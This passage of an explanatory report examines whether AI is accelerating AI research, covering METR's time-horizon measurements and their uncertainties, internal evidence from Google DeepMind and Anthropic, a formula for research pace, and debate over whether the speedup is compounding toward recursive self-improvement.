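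Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 for computing and other costs, then tried to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimated that, at best, AI was cheaper than people only for budgets up to $3,300. Companies now have better models, but the experiment shows that an agent can be good value for small improvements and poor value for larger ones.

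### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of the trend is METR's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it:

1. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task in a large collection, most of them software tasks.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for tasks of each length.
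4. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR's original data, from March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). Annual growth has therefore risen from 3.3-fold to tenfold, which means the exponential growth rate has nearly doubled.

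The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but it would not affect the growth rate. The growth rate could change if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

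Individual results are even less reliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites a model whose confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings, so one unusually high score is not evidence of faster progress. Few tasks are long enough to test the newest models, and timing people on them is expensive. In its January 2026 collection, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more.

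A 27-hour horizon also means that AI fails half of its attempts at tasks that take a person 27 hours. These tasks mostly have answers that a program can check, so the horizon does not show that AI can do any job of that length. METR's latest update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI systems useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

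AI looks much less capable on real work inside companies than on benchmarks, which are standard tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October.

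Part of the difference comes from whom METR timed, since an expert on a program may finish a task in a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer needs. Naam also had to guess how many failures at OpenAI were due to ambiguous or impossible requests. But the 80 percent threshold matters in practice because people have to check the work of an agent that often fails.

### Did progress speed up inside the companies?

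The progress described in Google DeepMind's October 2026 report looks most like the history of chips. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of model capabilities kept rising at a steady rate. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

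A month later, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. He attributed the lab's faster model development and recent gains to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop later AI, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect.

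These accounts may be compatible, since AI could have become a major source of Google's progress while harder problems kept the overall pace steady. The pace may also have changed after the October report, as Google released several more models that autumn. But as with chips, more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (quoted in Zvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

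This estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Naam notes that on Epoch's original index, about five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on such an index can represent exponential growth. A line that keeps getting steeper would represent super-exponential growth.

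Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say how much AI had sped up the work. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

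Other indices support the idea that progress sped up, but not on every kind of task. Epoch AI tested several for a change in slope and found an acceleration in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found none in WeirdML V2, in which models tackle unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. This may be because companies have not focused their recent training on this kind of work, but the benchmark also has too few early results to detect a moderate change.

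OpenAI published a different measure, which tracks how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. The models had kept improving through later stages of training, which the measure leaves out, so anyone who looked only at it would wrongly conclude that progress had stopped and suddenly restarted. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test the models on.

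### What could have caused a steeper slope?

Greenblatt's formula makes it easier to compare the possible causes if we also divide by the difficulty of the remaining problems:

**pace = (staff × AI's boost)^0.55 × computing for experiments^0.45 ÷ difficulty**

Every quantity in the table starts at 1, and the numbers are invented.

| What changes | Staff | AI's boost to each person | Computing for experiments | Difficulty | Pace |
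|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps, but problems get harder | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| AI helps | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Company adds staff and computing | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| AI helps, and company adds computing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| A new training method makes gains easier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In the first case, AI makes each researcher four times as productive, but the trend stays straight. Better tools could have coexisted with falling research productivity for chips in the same way. So a steady slope at Google DeepMind does not show that AI was useless there. The pace doubles in the other four cases, but in two of them AI does none of the extra work.

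METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. METR estimates that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from using AI, but considers this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Tadepalli objects that the computing used for experiments also matters. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computers. Suppose the company increases computing in proportion to AI's boost, as in the fourth case. Labour then accounts for 55 percent of the gain and computing for 45 percent, using Greenblatt's exponents. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent leaves 44 percent for AI labour. This is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI labour's share is below half.

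This is a good reason not to credit AI labour with the whole gain. But if the company bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also indirectly caused part of the gain from computing. Tadepalli's accounting suits a government that wants to predict what would happen if it limited computing for experiments. A prediction of what would happen if AI stopped helping should also count the computers that the company would no longer find worth buying.

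Growth in overall spending may explain much of the change. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for a large part of Anthropic's acceleration. The analysis does not settle how much AI contributed. Google has also increased its resources. Mint reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects. Companies do not publish enough data on their staff and experiments for outsiders to separate AI's contribution from that of spending and other inputs.

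New training methods are another possible cause of the acceleration. Reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaChip, works best when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy, so part of the acceleration may come from using reinforcement learning on a larger scale. METR also thinks causes other than AI labour played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew later.

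The apparent speedup also depends on the starting point. Naam argues that Anthropic's rapid gains came partly from catching up with its competitors, which can be easier than advancing beyond them. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. It also notes that the index could exaggerate improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

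### Has the acceleration begun to feed on itself?

A doubling in the pace of progress would not prove strong feedback, even if AI labour had caused all of it, because a one-off boost from AI would also speed up progress for a while. With strong feedback, progress should keep accelerating.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company's policy requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing or other inputs. METR's warning about an unusually slow starting period and Tadepalli's objection are relevant to whether Anthropic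 has met this test.

The data do not yet show whether the slope is still rising. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, found that Anthropic's index also fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Part of the apparent acceleration would then be a one-off effect of the new model family. But the jump alone does not explain the later results, which include models that Anthropic has not released.

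METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind several times as it received more data and is not confident in this conclusion. If progress sped up only once, as it did for chips in the 1990s, Anthropic's index should keep rising at about its current rate through 2027. If feedback is strong, the rate should increase again, unless harder problems or a shortage of computing power offset the feedback.
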